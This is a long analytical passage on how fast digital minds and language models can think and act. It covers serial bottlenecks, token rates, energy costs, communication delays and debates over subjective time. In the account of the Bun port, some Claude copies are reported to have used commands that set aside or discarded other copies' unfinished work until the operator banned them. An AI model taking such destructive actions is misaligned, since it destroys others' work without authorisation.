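Computer scientists describe the effect of serial work with Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a fraction s of a program's running time on one processor is serial, then n processors run the program faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

The factor compares many processors with one, and not a machine with a person. The table gives it for several serial fractions.

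| Serial fraction | 10 processors | 100 processors | 1,000 processors | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

With 1% serial work, going from 100 to 1,000 processors costs ten times as much hardware and less than doubles the speed.

Real machines can do worse than the law predicts, because it treats the serial part as fixed. Cerebras (2026), which makes chips for fast AI, explains that when operators split a language model across chips, every layer ends in a synchronisation step. Each added chip lengthens this step and leaves less arithmetic for each chip to do, until adding more chips makes the model slower. For example, if a layer needed 100 microseconds of arithmetic in total and 1 microsecond of synchronisation per chip, ten chips would finish it in 20 microseconds, but fifty would take 52. Cerebras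 sells an alternative to splitting models this way, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

### How fast current systems write

A language model writes each token using the ones before it, so it writes them one at a time. A person talking at 200 words a minute produces about 6.7 tokens a second, assuming two tokens a word. A model that writes 100 tokens a second is 15 times as fast.

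On ordinary chips, the strongest models run at about half that rate. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of independent measurements, lists OpenAI's flagship at 54 tokens a second, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 52.8.

Specialized hardware is much faster. Cerebras uses a whole silicon wafer as a single chip and spreads 44 gigabytes of memory among its 900,000 processing cores. Together, the cores can read this memory at 21 petabytes per second, about 2,600 times the rate of a B200. A large model needs several wafers, each holding some of its layers, so only intermediate results travel between them. OpenAI offered selected customers GPT-5.6 Sol on these chips at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). Digital Today reports that Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, was measured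 at 981 tokens a second, 23 times the median among services offering it.

VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* attributes the Kimi result partly to speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. When the guesses are right, the large model produces several tokens in one serial step.

The start-up Taalas has built one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, permanently into a chip. The company claims the chip generates over 17,000 tokens a second per user, a figure that heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* also attributes to the company.

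| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Multiple of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | ordinary service | 53 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | ordinary service | 54 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | ordinary service | 78 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | Cerebras | up to 750 | 110 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Cerebras | 981 | 150 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | model built into chip | 17,000 (claimed) | 2,600 |

### Writing speed and thinking speed

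None of these multiples measures a subjective speed-up. Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip writes over 300 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, but it is a far weaker model and could not do most of the work Astra can do, however fast it ran. Hidden reasoning also lowers the visible rate. If GPT-6 Astra wrote ten hidden tokens for each visible one, its visible output would fall to about 5 tokens a second, which is slower than speech.

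The speed ratio depends just as much on the human activity chosen for comparison. GPT-6 Astra is 8 times as fast as a person chatting and about 770 times as fast as a novelist who writes 1,000 words in an eight-hour day, although its novel might not be as good. Olin-Ammentorp cites research estimating that people speak at around ten bits of information per second, and solve Rubik's cubes and play video games at similar rates. This suggests people act at a similar pace in many activities, but the rates don't measure how much thinking goes into each bit.

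A model also has to process its prompt before it can start answering. With a 10,000-token prompt, Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras took 5.6 seconds to deliver a 500-token answer, according to Digital Today, while the model's official service took 163.7 seconds. Writing 500 tokens at 981 a second takes about half a second, so about nine-tenths of the 5.6 seconds went on processing the prompt and anything else that came before the answer. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* measured the delay before the first token with hidden reasoning switched off, and found that it grew with the length of the prompt. For two GPT-5.6 models, the delay grew faster as prompts got longer, while for two Claude models it grew at a nearly constant rate.

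Even so, models read much faster than they write, because they can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel. A person reading at 250 words a minute would need 20 minutes for those 10,000 tokens, over 200 times as long as Kimi K2.6 took to read them and answer. Reading and writing suit different hardware, and Cerebras and Nvidia have begun to sell systems in which Nvidia's chips read the prompt and Cerebras's chips write the reply.

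Timing finished tasks takes all of this into account. When Cerebras compared GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with the standard service, it finished professional assignments from GDPval 5.6 times as fast and hard examination questions 6.9 times as fast, both well below the 14-fold increase in writing speed. If the model wrote 14 times as fast throughout, Amdahl's law implies that writing had taken up 88% of the original time on the assignments and 92% on the questions. Instant writing would then make the assignments at most about 9 times as fast and the questions about 13 times as fast. However, OpenAI's figure of 14 is a maximum. If the typical increase was smaller, writing took up more of the original time and these limits would be higher.

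### A year's programming in 11 days

Those tests compared a machine with itself. One of the best-documented comparisons with human work is the port of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had copies of Anthropic's Claude translate all 535,496 lines. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published that July, Sumner (2026) reports that the work took 11 days and that the new version passed the whole existing test suite. It also introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he isn't a neutral source.

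He ran about 50 workflows over the 11 days. In a typical workflow, one copy of Claude wrote or repaired code, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 copies each, or 64 in total.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have taken about a year to do the port by hand, which makes the 11-day port about 33 times faster. The gain came from using 21 times as many workers, each working nearly five times as many hours a week. The 64 copies ran day and night and put in about 16,900 hours, while three engineers each working 1,800 hours a year would have put in 5,400. Each copy therefore did only about a third as much work per hour as an engineer, so fast thinking doesn't explain the gain.

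That third is a rough figure. Fewer than 64 copies ran for much of the time, and if the average was 20, each copy did as much per hour as an engineer. Many of the copies also spent their time checking the others' work. The year of human labour is one expert's guess about a project that Sumner says his team would never have attempted by hand.

The token counts support the same conclusion. Together, the 64 copies wrote 690 million tokens at 726 a second, over 100 times the rate of human speech. Each copy averaged 11 tokens a second, less than twice as fast as a person talks. For every token they wrote, the copies also reread more than 100 tokens that the system had already processed.

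Most of the work of porting a program is easy to divide among many workers. Bun had 1,448 Zig files, and a copy could translate one without waiting for the rest. At the peak the copies wrote 1,300 lines a minute, though none of this code worked yet. The later stages had to happen in order, because the code had to compile before anyone could test it, and each round of tests exposed faults to fix before the next. When the new version first ran on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed. The copies reduced this to 23 in two days, and got every test to pass on Linux after another day and a half.

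Teams of digital minds, like teams of processors, also lose some speed because they have to coordinate. About two minutes into the full translation, some copies were using commands that set aside or discarded other copies' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and split the copies among four separate versions of the project.

### Why faster replies use more energy

Serving one user quickly usually takes more energy per token than serving many users slowly, because fewer users share each fetch of the model from memory. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy like this:

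energy per token ≈ (mb + k) ÷ b

Here b is the batch size, the number of requests that the chips serve together. Fetching the model takes k joules per step whatever the batch size, and each request adds m joules. The formula simplifies to m + k ÷ b, so larger batches bring the energy per token down towards m but never below it.

Larger batches also make each request take longer. Suppose k is 32 joules, m is 0.5 joules, and each step takes 10 milliseconds plus 0.1 milliseconds for every request in the batch. These numbers are invented but plausible for a server with eight chips.

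| Batch size | Joules per token | Tokens per second for each user | Multiple of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5 | 99 | 15 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 93 | 14 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 61 | 9 |
| 256 | 0.63 | 28 | 4 |

Cutting the batch size from 64 to 8 makes each reply 1.5 times as fast and multiplies its energy use by 4.5. Cutting it from 8 to 1 multiplies energy use by a further seven but increases speed by only 7%. Raising it from 64 to 256 more than halves the speed and saves only about a third of the energy.

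Measurements agree with this pattern, though few isolate the effect of batch size. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers should report joules per token, collects figures for models with about 65 billion parameters on H100 chips. One configuration used about 3.5 joules per token in batches of 8, and another used about 1.1 in batches of 24. By the formula, tripling the batch size can divide the energy per token by at most three, and only if fetching the model uses all of that energy. The measured drop was slightly larger, so the second configuration probably also gained from its design, which stores processed text more compactly.

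Prices rise with speed too. On 7 February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 (Willison 2026, *7th February 2026*). This mode produced text 2.5 times as fast as the standard mode and cost six times as much, at $150 per million output tokens instead of $25. Anthropic recommended the standard mode for long unattended jobs, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*.

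Price is only loosely tied to energy, because a company can charge more for speed when customers will pay for it. Vercel's *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)* lists the fast mode of the newer Opus 5 at $50 per million output tokens and describes it as allocating more computing to each request. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* again puts the speedup at about 2.5 times. If the standard price is still $25, fast mode has gone from six times the standard price to twice the standard price in a few months, so much of the original premium probably did not come from the cost of electricity.

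### Does cost rise in proportion to speed?

Hanson claims that the cost of running an emulation is nearly proportional to its speed, up to what he calls the "top cheap" speed. If so, an hour of the emulation's own life costs about the same at any speed below that limit. A language model's tokens, by contrast, cost more when they are generated faster. A user of the original fast mode paid six times as much per token and received 2.5 times as many tokens per second, so an hour of continuous output cost 15 times as much. At double the standard price per token, the hour would cost five times as much, and if cost were proportional to speed, it would cost 2.5 times as much.

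This counts against Hanson's claim less than it seems to. The batching example uses extra energy because it gives up the savings of shared fetching. A brain emulation would have few such savings to give up, since each person's synapses are different, and copies of one emulation could share a fetch only briefly, until learning changed their synapses. An emulation would therefore start at a batch size of 1. If its operator then spread it over ten times as many chips, each chip would fetch a tenth as much data in a tenth of the time, and the energy per step would hardly change. Cost does rise in proportion to speed in that range, as Hanson says, but each step already takes a lot of energy before the speedup. In the example above, an unshared token takes 32.5 joules, and a token in a batch of 64 takes one.

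Cost also stops being proportional to speed when an emulation runs so slowly that memory is most of its cost, because a slower emulation needs just as much memory. Grace points out that halving the speed then saves little.

The upper range of speeds depends on the top cheap speed, which Hanson accepts could be lower than a million times human speed if energy and cooling are expensive. On today's hardware it would be much lower. Synchronisation alone could limit an emulation to a few hundred or a few thousand times human speed, and at the central estimate the machine's size would start to limit speed at about 10,000 times. Past those points, extra processors would add cost but little speed. The "thousands of times" that Shulman and Bostrom expect is therefore near the limit of present hardware, and millions of times would require machines of a very different design.

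Some new designs avoid the trade-off between speed and energy by storing each parameter where the arithmetic happens, so the chip doesn't have to fetch the model from memory. Taalas lists its server at 2.5 kilowatts. If the whole server worked for one user at 17,000 tokens a second, it would use 0.15 joules per token. Per parameter used, that is about a seventh of the energy Yang and Armour measured for Qwen3-235B on chips that many users shared. If the company's figures are right, its chip is both faster and more efficient. But the manufacturer fixes the parameters when it makes the chip, and a mind that keeps learning needs rewritable memory.

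## What a fast mind has to wait for

Suppose a project takes a person 100 days, 90 spent thinking and 10 waiting for results. A faster mind would shorten only the 90 days of thinking.

| Speed-up | Thinking | Waiting | Total | Gain | Waiting in subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 days | 10 days | 100 days | 1 | 10 days |
| 10 | 9 days | 10 days | 19 days | 5.3 | 100 days |
| 100 | 22 hours | 10 days | 10.9 days | 9.2 | 2.7 years |
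| 1,000 | 2.2 hours | 10 days | 10.1 days | 9.9 | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 | 8 seconds | 10 days | 10 days | 10 | 27,000 years |

The project can't go more than ten times faster, however quickly the mind thinks. Amdahl's law applies here again, with the outside world as the serial part. The last column assumes the mind keeps running at full speed while it waits.

### Signals and distance

People hardly notice a delay of a tenth of a second in conversation. For a mind with a speed-up of s, a tenth of a subjective second lasts 0.1 ÷ s seconds by the clock. Light travels 300,000 kilometres a second, so in that time it covers:

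distance in kilometres = 300,000 × 0.1 ÷ s = 30,000 ÷ s

That distance is 30 kilometres at 1,000 times human speed and 30 metres at a million times. A reply has to travel back, so two people talking can be only half as far apart. At 1,000 times human speed, the limit is 15 kilometres, and Hanson gives the same limit for his kilo-ems to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Optical fibre carries signals at about 70% of the speed of light (Sandberg 2018, *There is plenty of time at the bottom*), which reduces the limit to about 10 kilometres.

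Over longer distances, delays would make a fast mind's conversations more like exchanges of letters. *Subjective relativity, time dilation and divergence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the delay between distant points on the internet at 200 to 300 milliseconds. At 1,000 times human speed, 250 milliseconds is about four subjective minutes, and at a million times it is about three days. The essay compares the million-fold case to the era before the telegraph and predicts that fast minds would split into isolated cultures. The comparison overstates the delay a little, since the Pony Express took about ten days to carry a letter across the American West. But fast minds would also receive less data per subjective second. At a million times human speed, a connection that carries a gigabyte per second delivers a kilobyte per subjective second.

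Distance also limits how many fast minds can form one community. If every member must be able to talk to every other, a community running at 1,000 times human speed must fit in a circle about 15 kilometres wide. Faster minds need a smaller circle and bigger machines. The table uses the central case of 1,000 watts per brain-equivalent, with 120-kilowatt racks that each take up 3 square metres on a single floor.

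| Speed-up | Width of the circle | Power per mind | Minds that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 km | 1 megawatt | 7 million |
| 10,000 | 1.5 km | 10 megawatts | 7,000 |
| 100,000 | 150 m | 100 megawatts | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 15 m | 1 gigawatt | none |

Each tenfold increase in speed cuts the number of minds by a factor of 1,000, because the circle's area shrinks a hundredfold and each mind fills ten times as much of it. More efficient hardware and buildings with many floors would raise these numbers. At 1,000 times human speed, power would limit the number of minds long before distance did. Seven million such minds would draw 7 terawatts, about a third of humanity's energy use.

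A single mind has to be more compact than a community, because its parts exchange signals more often than people do. Signals in the fastest nerve fibres cross a brain in 1.25 milliseconds. For light to cross a machine in the same subjective time, the machine can be at most 375 metres wide at 1,000 times human speed, and 38 centimetres at a million times. Circuit-board signals travel at half the speed of light, which halves both limits.

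*Subjective relativity, time dilation and divergence* also describes a mind a billion times as fast as a human's, and concludes that its core would have to fit inside a desktop computer. The essay gives the speed of light for such a mind as 300 centimetres per subjective second, but the correct figure is 30. Light would need about a subjective second to cross the desktop box. To match the brain's crossing time of 1.25 milliseconds, the machine would have to be less than 0.4 millimetres wide.

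### Small bodies for fast minds

Some digital minds might control physical bodies. A limb has a natural frequency, the rate at which it swings or springs back most easily, and moving it much faster takes a lot of force. Hanson argues that a faster mind therefore suits a smaller body. For objects of the same shape and material, the time a natural vibration takes is proportional to length. A body a thousandth as tall as a person's would vibrate a thousand times as fast, which would suit a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast. If the person is 1.7 metres tall, that body would be 1.7 millimetres tall, in line with Hanson's estimate of about a millimetre.

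Gravity would seem much weaker to a mind in such a body. An object takes 0.6 seconds to fall 1.7 metres and 19 milliseconds to fall 1.7 millimetres, but at 1,000 times human speed, those 19 milliseconds would feel like 19 seconds. Hanson adds that winds would seem stronger.

Studies of animals give the argument some support. *Running, hopping and trotting*, a study of how animals bounce as they move, found that the natural frequency of the bounce falls as body mass rises, and that the trend is similar across species and gaits. Running and trotting animals take steps at about that frequency. Large animals also wait longer for nerve signals. *Bigger isn't always better* reports average nerve speeds of 70 metres a second in elephants and 42 in shrews. Since an elephant's limb is about 100 times as long as a shrew's, a signal takes about 60 times as long to travel down it.

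The tiny body could not contain its own mind on present hardware, because the central case at 1,000 times human speed needs about eight racks of equipment. The body would have to be controlled remotely and stay within a few kilometres of its computer. It would also see poorly. Sandberg points out that the world is dim to fast sensors because less light arrives in each sampling interval. At this speed, an office lit at 500 lux would provide as much light per subjective second as a 0.5-lux room does for a person, which is slightly brighter than full moonlight. An eye a thousandth as wide would reduce the light collected by a further factor of a million.

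A mind could instead keep a human-sized robot and put up with the delay. If the robot's arm takes half a second to respond, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed waits about eight subjective minutes for each movement. The mind could also do without a physical body. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, mentions being virtual as one way to cope with a slow world. A virtual body can move as fast as its owner thinks, but it can't handle physical objects such as test tubes.

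### Experiments, factories and people

To a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, a half-hour drive across a city would feel like three weeks, and an hour's wait for an email reply would feel like six. Hanson expects that emulated minds (ems) at this speed would therefore make most goods locally and have little interest in space travel. He writes that faster thinking alone should not much increase economic growth. He estimates that an em economy would double in size every few weeks, mainly because factories would need about that long to make their own mass in new equipment. An em at this speed would experience three weeks as about 57 years.

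Fast minds would have to wait for computers too. If a simulation takes an hour on ordinary hardware, a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, waits about six subjective weeks for it. Better chips might speed up the simulation, but if they speed up the mind equally, the subjective wait stays the same.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He uses an idea from economics to ask what they could achieve. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help once it runs out of planes. Similarly, he writes, extra intelligence stops helping when something else is in short supply.

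Amodei lists five possible limits on what a fast mind can do. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human trials years. Data may also be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas but too few results to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times as precise extend it by only about ten days. Laws and habits also slow things down, and an AI that respected people would not override them. The last limit is physics, which rules out sending messages faster than light at any level of intelligence.

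### Can thought shorten the wait?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly had earlier argued that speeding up thought can't speed up progress very much, because slower processes soon become the bottleneck, according to a summary in *Superintelligence 6*, another part of the reading guide. Amodei accepts that the bottlenecks are real but thinks intelligence can gradually get around most of them, for example by finding a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei still gives the bottlenecks too much weight, and doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way to speed them up or avoid them.

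Planning can shorten a wait. Suppose one of 1,024 compounds kills a bacterium, and each test takes a week because the bacterium has to grow. Testing the compounds one by one could take almost 20 years. Testing a mixture of half the remaining compounds each week would find the right one in ten weeks, provided that the compounds don't interfere with each other. A laboratory with 1,024 dishes could test all of them separately in one week. Neither better planning nor more equipment can reduce the time below a week unless someone finds a test that doesn't depend on growth.

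Fast minds would have a strong reason to look for such shortcuts. In the 100-day project, a mind at 1,000 times human speed could spend another 900 subjective days on planning and delay the result by less than one day. If the extra planning halved the waiting, the project would take about six days instead of ten. Simulation could replace some experiments, though researchers would need data to build one they could trust. Other waits are harder to avoid. Finding out whether a drug is safe after five years takes five years, and adding more participants doesn't shorten that.

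Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that with many more talented researchers, the field could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One of his examples is the gene-editing method CRISPR, which comes from a bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s. They took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. He adds that many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

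The CRISPR example shows that a missing idea can hold up progress for decades. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Amodei picked famous successes, and slow experiments or missing instruments may have delayed other discoveries. Even the gain he forecasts is far from proportional to the number and speed of digital minds. He expects a gain of tenfold or more from millions of minds that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He later told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI models had improved roughly as he expected, but that is weak evidence of how fast laboratories can work.

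Tests from 2026 show that waiting takes up a larger share of the time as AI speeds up, even in work done entirely on computers. When Cerebras sped up GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of time on professional assignments spent on anything other than writing rose from 12% to 65%, assuming the model wrote 14 times as fast throughout. That share includes reading the prompt, so not all of it was waiting for something outside the model.

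The port of Bun shows a similar pattern. At their peak rate, the copies of Claude could have written all the code in about seven hours, but the project took 11 days, much of it spent on rounds of compiling, testing and repair. The copies were also thinking during those rounds, so it is unclear from these figures how much time quicker tests would have saved. Neither case involved a laboratory, where each round could take days or weeks.

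Human review can also limit how much AI speeds up work. If an AI spends five minutes on a job that takes a professional 3.2 hours, and a person then spends 30 minutes checking the result, the job is done 5.5 times as fast as it would be without the AI. Making the AI ten times faster raises the speedup to only 6.3 times.

### Slowing down and pausing

If a mind keeps running at 1,000 times human speed through a ten-day wait, it uses 27 years' worth of thinking energy on a project that needs 90 days of thought. Over 99% of that energy is used during the wait, which the mind could avoid by pausing. One commenter on *Subjective relativity, time dilation and divergence* wrote that anyone bored of watching a bullet cross a room could "go to sleep for a few milliseconds". Language models already do this to some extent, since a model that starts a test generates no text until the result comes back.

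Pausing frees the hardware for other work, though the result doesn't arrive earlier. A mind at 1,000 times human speed needs its machine for only 2.2 hours of the ten-day project, so the same machine could handle about 112 such projects at once, switching between them as results came in. If there were enough independent projects, and enough laboratories to run 112 sets of experiments, the machine would do about 1,000 times as much work as one person who also used every wait productively.

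The savings are smaller if nobody else uses the machine, because idle machines still draw a lot of power. An operator has to switch the machine off to save most of the energy. Moving a large brain emulation's memory to storage over a 100-gigabit link would take 13 hours, and loading it back would take another 13. That might be worth doing during a ten-day wait, but not while waiting for an email reply.

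A mind can also slow down without stopping. If a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human slows to human speed for a ten-minute talk with a person, the talk takes ten subjective minutes instead of a week. If cost is proportional to speed, it also costs a thousandth as much. Slowing down also relaxes the limit on distance. At ten times human speed, a mind can converse with anyone within 1,500 kilometres. Memory costs limit how far it is worth slowing down. Grace reports Hanson's estimate that the slowest worthwhile speed is around a ten-billionth of human speed, with a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth. At a ten-billionth of human speed, a ten-day wait would take less than a ten-thousandth of a subjective second.

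Fast thinking is most valuable when a decision can't wait. Sandberg gives the example of a car's airbag system, which has to decide whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. A mind at 1,000 times human speed would have 15 to 30 subjective seconds to decide, if it was already awake or a simple sensor could wake it in time.

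## Whether a faster mind has more time

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed gets through a year of thought in 8.8 hours. Counting those hours as a year of life assumes premise 5 of the argument, that time in a life is measured at the mind's own rate. Engineers can't test that premise by measuring elapsed time or power use, and philosophers disagree about it.

The usual statement of the idea that a faster mind has more time comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). In their example, an emulated brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original watches someone drop a coffee mug. It experiences each second as 17 minutes, so it finishes the newspaper and sends a few emails before the mug lands. If a court sentenced it to four years in prison, that could mean four calendar years, which it would experience as 4,000 years, or four subjective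 years, which would pass in 35 hours. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also ask whether a fast AI in pain should get relief before a human in pain, because the AI would experience more pain during each second of delay.

Under their Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, when the length of an experience has moral importance in its own right, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They offer the principle as an illustration and explicitly do not argue for it. Shulman and Bostrom rely on it when they count a fast mind's subjective years as years of life.

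### The same-computation argument

Tomasik (2011) started an online discussion of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's questions in *Sentience and clock speed*. Pablo Stafforini argued there that a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure and pain should care which computation runs, not how fast it runs. Tomasik agreed, replying that if a program takes 20 steps to produce happiness, those steps matter equally at any speed.

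Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps.

1. What a mind experiences depends only on the computation it performs.
2. Running a program faster doesn't change the computation.
3. A fast run and a slow run of the same mind therefore contain the same experience.
4. The same experience is worth the same to whoever has it.

It follows that a year of pleasant thoughts is worth as much if it takes nine hours to run as if it takes twelve months. The same hardware can run about a thousand such years of thought in one calendar year. The argument relies on step 1, which people who think consciousness depends on biology reject.

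### Three quantities with one name

"Subjective time" can mean three things that can vary separately: how long someone judges an episode to have lasted, how finely they perceive events in time, and how much mental activity takes place per second of clock time.

| Case | Judged duration | Fineness of perception | Mental activity per clock second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dull hour | longer than an hour | normal | about normal |
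| A bird that sees faster flicker | unknown | higher than ours | unknown |
| An emulation and its virtual world, both at double speed | normal by the virtual clock | normal by the virtual clock | doubled |

A train passenger who guesses that an hour's delay lasted 90 minutes has not gained half an hour of life. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen makes the same point in *Welfare and Felt Duration*: someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also set such errors aside. They add that a stimulant drug may make thoughts race without speeding up the brain's basic computations, so that the user has more thoughts but spends less subjective time on each. They therefore use "subjective time" to mean something close to the third quantity.

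Being able to see faster changes doesn't guarantee more thought. A bird might see a flicker that people miss and still have no more thoughts per second than they do. Time can also feel slower without any improvement in perception. People in danger often report that time slowed down, but Mogensen cites an experiment on frightening free falls that found no improvement in participants' ability to see rapid changes.

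If an operator doubles the speed of both the emulation and its virtual world, clocks there still keep pace with the emulation's thoughts, and nothing seems slow to it. If the operator doubles only the emulation's speed, the virtual world appears to run at half speed. The world therefore looks slow only when the mind has sped up relative to its surroundings. Premise 5 has to be about the amount of mental activity, because that is the only one of the three quantities that doubles in both cases.

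### Animals that see faster

Jason Schukraft looked for differences in subjective time between species to help animal welfare funders decide where to spend. In Rethink Priorities' *The subjective experience of time*, he estimated a chance of about 70% that morally relevant differences exist across the animal kingdom. Rethink Priorities concluded that, all else being equal, songbirds and honey bees probably suffer more per minute of pain than animals with slower rates of experience.

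Much of the discussion concerns critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady. This threshold is about 60 flashes a second for people and 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small songbird. If subjective time rose in proportion, an hour of pain for the flycatcher would count as nearly two and a half hours. Rethink Priorities found published thresholds for more than 70 species, ranging from about 7 to about 200 flashes a second, and noted that apparently similar animals sometimes have very different ones. In a thesis, Clinton Haarlem found that thresholds also varied substantially among healthy volunteers but were stable in each person. If the threshold measured subjective time, people with higher thresholds would experience more time in a year than people with lower ones.

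In *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?*, Schukraft gives the measure only about a 40% chance of roughly tracking subjective time, and then only under ideal conditions. Limited experimental evidence suggests that it doesn't track differences in people's estimates of duration, which differences in subjective time might plausibly cause. Evolution could also have favoured faster vision for other reasons. Schukraft adds in *Research summary* that only a handful of studies have tried to measure differences in subjective time directly, all of them in humans.

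Another candidate is the average firing rate of neurons. Tomasik found a theoretical calculation based on brain glucose use that gives 6.18 spikes a second for a mouse and 1.68 for a human. On that measure, a mouse would live 3.7 times as fast as a person. He doubted that firing rate was a good proxy and thought that differences this small might not be worth much attention.

None of this can show how much time a digital mind has. In animals, sharp timing, quick reactions and small bodies tend to occur together, so one may be a clue to another, but an engineer can choose each separately. A security camera that records 1,000 frames a second resolves flicker better than any bird, but attaching it to a slow program would not make the program think faster. The highest flicker threshold in Schukraft's collection is also only about 30 times the lowest, whereas people who write about digital minds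 discuss factors of thousands or millions. His work does raise the question of whether a faster rate of experience would matter morally if it existed, which applies equally to animals and machines.

### Mogensen's case against felt duration

Mogensen argues that nobody has given a good reason to think a faster mind has more time. He compares two pains of the same intensity that last equally long by the clock, where one feels longer. He argues that the one that feels longer need not be worse, although most people at first think it must be.

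1. Mistaken beliefs about how long a pain lasted don't make it better or worse, so if subjective duration matters, it must be *felt* duration, the experience of time passing at a certain rate.
2. People have only a hazy idea of what felt duration is, so they should judge its importance by looking at what it consists in.
3. One plausible theory explains felt duration by the speed of a person's thoughts relative to outside events, and that speed doesn't matter in itself.
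4. Another plausible theory explains it by the number of separate frames that make up an experience, and that number doesn't matter in itself either.
5. No other known theory does better.

He concludes that there is no good reason to believe that felt duration affects welfare in its own right.

The theory in premise 3, which Mogensen calls cognitivism, comes from the philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips. They use it to explain cases such as that of a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour. The few seconds before the car stopped seemed to him like five minutes. On their account, the student's thoughts sped up, so the car seemed slow by comparison. Mogensen accepts that this may be correct, but he denies that a pain gets worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts, memories and imaginings move faster alongside it. Faster thinking might change how intense a pain is, for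 instance by drawing attention towards it, but any difference in how bad the pain is would then come from its intensity.

He also doubts that the theory can compare very different minds, because nobody has a natural unit for an amount of conscious thought. Asking whether a hummingbird or an emulation thinks more in a minute may be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. An observer can measure an exact emulation by counting how many seconds of the original brain's activity it has reproduced, but this method doesn't work for an AI built from scratch.

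Premise 4 draws on evidence that experience may come in frames. People watching a spinning disc in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels can appear to do on film. In another experiment, volunteers watched a stream of lines with small sideways shifts in it. Two opposite shifts cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. When the experimenters showed three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, the second cancelled with the first and not the third, although it was closer to the third. The brain seems to have processed the first two as one batch. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme proposes that each frame feels like one unit of time, so an event that fills more frames feels longer.

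Mogensen objects to the idea that pain in twice as many frames of experience is twice as much pain, because a mind could in principle have continuous experience, with no frames to count. If each unbroken stretch of consciousness counted as one experience, eight hours of unbroken pain would be no worse for such a mind than one second.

He offers two explanations of why frames might still matter. Finer perception could expose peaks of pain that coarser perception averages out, and some philosophers think that intense pain is disproportionately bad. Suppose the badness of a pain is the square of its intensity. A pain that alternates between 2 and 8 then has an average badness of 34, while a steady pain of 5 has a badness of 25. But this gives no reason to think that finer perception makes a steady pain worse.

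The other explanation supposes that consciousness flickers on and off. If each burst of pain lasts x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds, packing the bursts closer together can make a pain worse by at most:

maximum increase = 1 + y ÷ x

If consciousness came in bursts of 10 milliseconds separated by gaps of 90, filling the gaps could increase conscious time at most tenfold. For a millionfold increase, people would have to be conscious for only a millionth of their waking lives. The pain would be worse because it filled more clock time, so this explanation supports clock time as the measure.

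Premise 5 of Mogensen's argument is the least secure. He says he can't prove it and presents the paper as a challenge to anyone who has a better theory. His argument also weakens premise 5 of the case for digital minds less than it may appear to. An emulation in a virtual world sped up to match it never feels that time is passing slowly, so anyone who credits it with a year of life in nine hours is counting its thoughts, not relying on a feeling of slowness.

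### Simone's many lives

Mogensen considers that version through a thought experiment. Tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman named Simone, from birth to death. Engineers later use the recording to simulate her life at several speeds. One run takes less than an hour, another decades. Many people feel sure that all the runs are equally good for the person living them, since she goes through the same experiences and can't tell the difference.

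Mogensen thinks that a mind's inability to tell two experiences apart proves little about whether they are equally bad. He imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain, in one case for one second and in another for two. Each instant of the shorter pain can be paired with the instant twice as far into the longer one, so half a second into the first corresponds to one second into the second. The mind could not tell the paired instants apart, yet the longer pain is surely worse.

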